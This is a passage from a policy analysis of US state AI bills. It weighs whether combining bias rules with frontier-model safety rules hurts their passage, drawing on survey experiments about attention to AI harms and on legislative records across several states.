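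The claim about joint acts must therefore be that joining the rules weakens them more than they would have been weakened anyway. Connecticut's drafting history offers little support for that claim. The committee's version of the frontier section was already a whistleblower rule that required no published framework, so Maroney did not trade that requirement away on the Senate floor. Lamont had opposed stronger duties on employers in 2025, when the bill had no catastrophe rule, so he would probably have insisted on a weak bias rule in a separate bill too.

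Causation may also run the other way. If weak rules are easier to combine, joint acts will tend to be weak even when joining the rules does no damage. A sponsor can put two mild rules in one act because neither provokes much resistance, whereas a sponsor with a demanding rule has more reason to keep it separate. Mild frontier rules can win support even from people generally wary of regulation. For example, the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for frontier AI.

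### Displacement

Critics of the focus on catastrophe believe it can hurt bias rules even when the bills are separate. They argue that dramatic warnings draw the public's and politicians' limited attention for AI away from present harms, and that lawmakers act on what gets attention. A 2023 *Nature* editorial urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday", according to *Big bang, low bar*. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords has warned that such fears must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

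The best test of the claim about attention comes from three survey experiments by Hoes and Gilardi. They recruited different participants for each experiment through Prolific, an online survey platform, and balanced the samples by ideology and gender. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, that May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

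The researchers assigned each participant to one of four groups. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI's threats to humanity, another read five about immediate harms such as bias, and a third read five about AI's benefits. The control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that writing style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated what harm AI could cause. In the second and third experiments, they also rated how likely each harm was within ten years and how much it would matter if it happened.

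The table shows the average effect of reading the headlines about threats to humanity. An asterisk marks effects that stayed statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.

| Rating | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI could cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI could cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Immediate harm is likely | 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
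| Immediate harm would have a large impact | 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The experiments offer little evidence that headlines about catastrophe distracted people from bias. Distraction would make the figures for immediate harm negative, but only one is, and it narrowly missed significance after the correction. In the larger June experiment, that effect was slightly positive. In February, these headlines made people slightly more concerned about what AI could do now. In June, all groups rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

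This is good evidence against the idea that frightening headlines make ordinary people forget about bias. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further and says the claim of distraction "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, saying in a University of Zurich announcement that debate about long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems.

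The experiments don't establish how legislators behave. Participants answered questions after reading five headlines, whereas a legislator hears from lobbyists, constituents and party leaders for months. Participants could also rate every harm highly without having to choose between them, but a committee chair who is equally worried about bias and bioweapons may have time to schedule only one of the bills. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the results are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to political agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

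The legislative record gives mixed support to the theory that frontier laws displace bias laws. California fits it in 2025, when Newsom signed SB 53 and vetoed SB 7 while AB 1018 remained pending. New York also fits, at least in 2025. But California's broad bias bill died in 2024 even though Newsom later vetoed that year's frontier bill. Colorado dropped its bias duties in a year when no frontier law was competing with them, and Illinois passed its bias law long before its frontier law.

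On the last day for signing bills in 2026, Newsom approved SB 947, a rule on bias in clinical software, and a law requiring gene synthesis companies to verify their customers, according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). The gene synthesis law doesn't regulate AI models, but it addresses one of the dangers that frontier laws target. Newsom was evidently willing to act on both discrimination and biological catastrophe on the same day.

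Frontier bills are a small part of the competition for floor time. The California State Senate's *Senate Daily Summary* (2026) shows that on August 31, 2026, while AB 1018 was waiting for a vote, the Senate took final votes on about fifty of its own bills, on subjects such as home insurance, smog checks and film tax credits. If AB 1018 lost its place to another bill that day, that bill probably had nothing to do with AI.

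### Rival explanations

Four other factors explain much of the table without any reference to bundling.

The number of firms a bill regulates may also help explain whether it survived. Three of the four separate frontier bills became law, and each applies to a handful of developers. Broad bias bills affect thousands of businesses and mostly failed or shrank. There are exceptions, however. SB 1047 also covered few companies, but Newsom vetoed it. Illinois's HB 3773 covers many employers, and Governor Pritzker signed it, probably because it added little to their existing duties.

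Whether developers consented matches the outcomes of the frontier bills better. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, and Anthropic stopped short of endorsing it. Anthropic supported SB 53, the revised RAISE Act and SB 315, and all three are law. It is hard to tell how much that support mattered, because sponsors had usually weakened the bills before getting it. Illinois's SB 315 is some evidence that consent matters apart from how weak a bill is, because Anthropic supported it even though it requires audits, which California and New York had dropped from their bills.

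The governor also matters. Polis signed a broad bias bill despite his doubts, while Lamont threatened to veto a similar one and Youngkin did veto one. But knowing who the governor is isn't enough to predict the outcome, since Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and SB 7 and then signed a weaker successor to each.

The year may matter for two reasons. First, politicians became more willing to regulate AI. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations. Some are forging ahead* (Associated Press, 2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI, which the president had warned them against six months earlier. Second, later sponsors could copy a law that had already passed elsewhere. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) describes Illinois's law as modelled on those of California and New York. The three frontier laws are therefore not independent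 tests of whether a separate bill can pass, because California's enactment of SB 53 made the other two easier to pass.

### Why twenty bills are too few

Separate bills became law more often than joint ones, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Eight of the fifteen separate bills became law, compared with one of the five joint bills. If someone picked five of these twenty bills at random, one or none of the five would be a law about 22 percent of the time.

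The success rate also depends on the stage at which a bill must contain both kinds of rule to count as joint. Connecticut's 2024 bill and Virginia's HB 747 lost their common duties in committee, and the Vermont bills never got a vote. Connecticut's 2026 act is the only bill that contained both kinds when a chamber voted on it. Counting only that act gives a success rate of 100 percent, from a single case. Including the other bills gives 20 percent, and either way of counting is reasonable.

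Even a much larger difference would be hard to attribute to bundling. Suppose we classify each bill by whether it is joint or separate, whether it covers many firms or few, whether developers consent to it, whether the governor is willing or reluctant, and whether it comes before 2026. That gives 32 combinations, more than the number of bills in the table, and most combinations have no bill to compare.

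The closest pairs in the table don't isolate the effect of bundling either. Maroney's 2025 and 2026 bills had the same sponsor and governor, and only the 2026 bill contained a frontier rule. But the bias rules, the rest of the bill and public opinion had also changed, and any of these could explain why Lamont signed it. SB 1047 and SB 53 also shared a sponsor and governor, but neither contained bias rules, so their different outcomes had causes other than bundling.

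There may be other joint bills that nobody has studied. The bills in the table are mostly famous ones, which attracted news coverage because they passed, nearly passed or provoked a veto. Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2025), in *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*, collected 1,564 state bills on AI and automated decisions from January 2023 to mid-April 2025. Searching that collection for bills that define both a consequential decision and a frontier model could find joint bills that failed with little attention. The collection may also contain separate bills that failed this way, which the table leaves out.

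More failures of joint bills would still not show what would have happened to the same rules in separate bills. A better test would be to compare a governor's decision on a joint bill one year with the same governor's decisions on nearly identical rules in two separate bills the next, but no state has had such a case.
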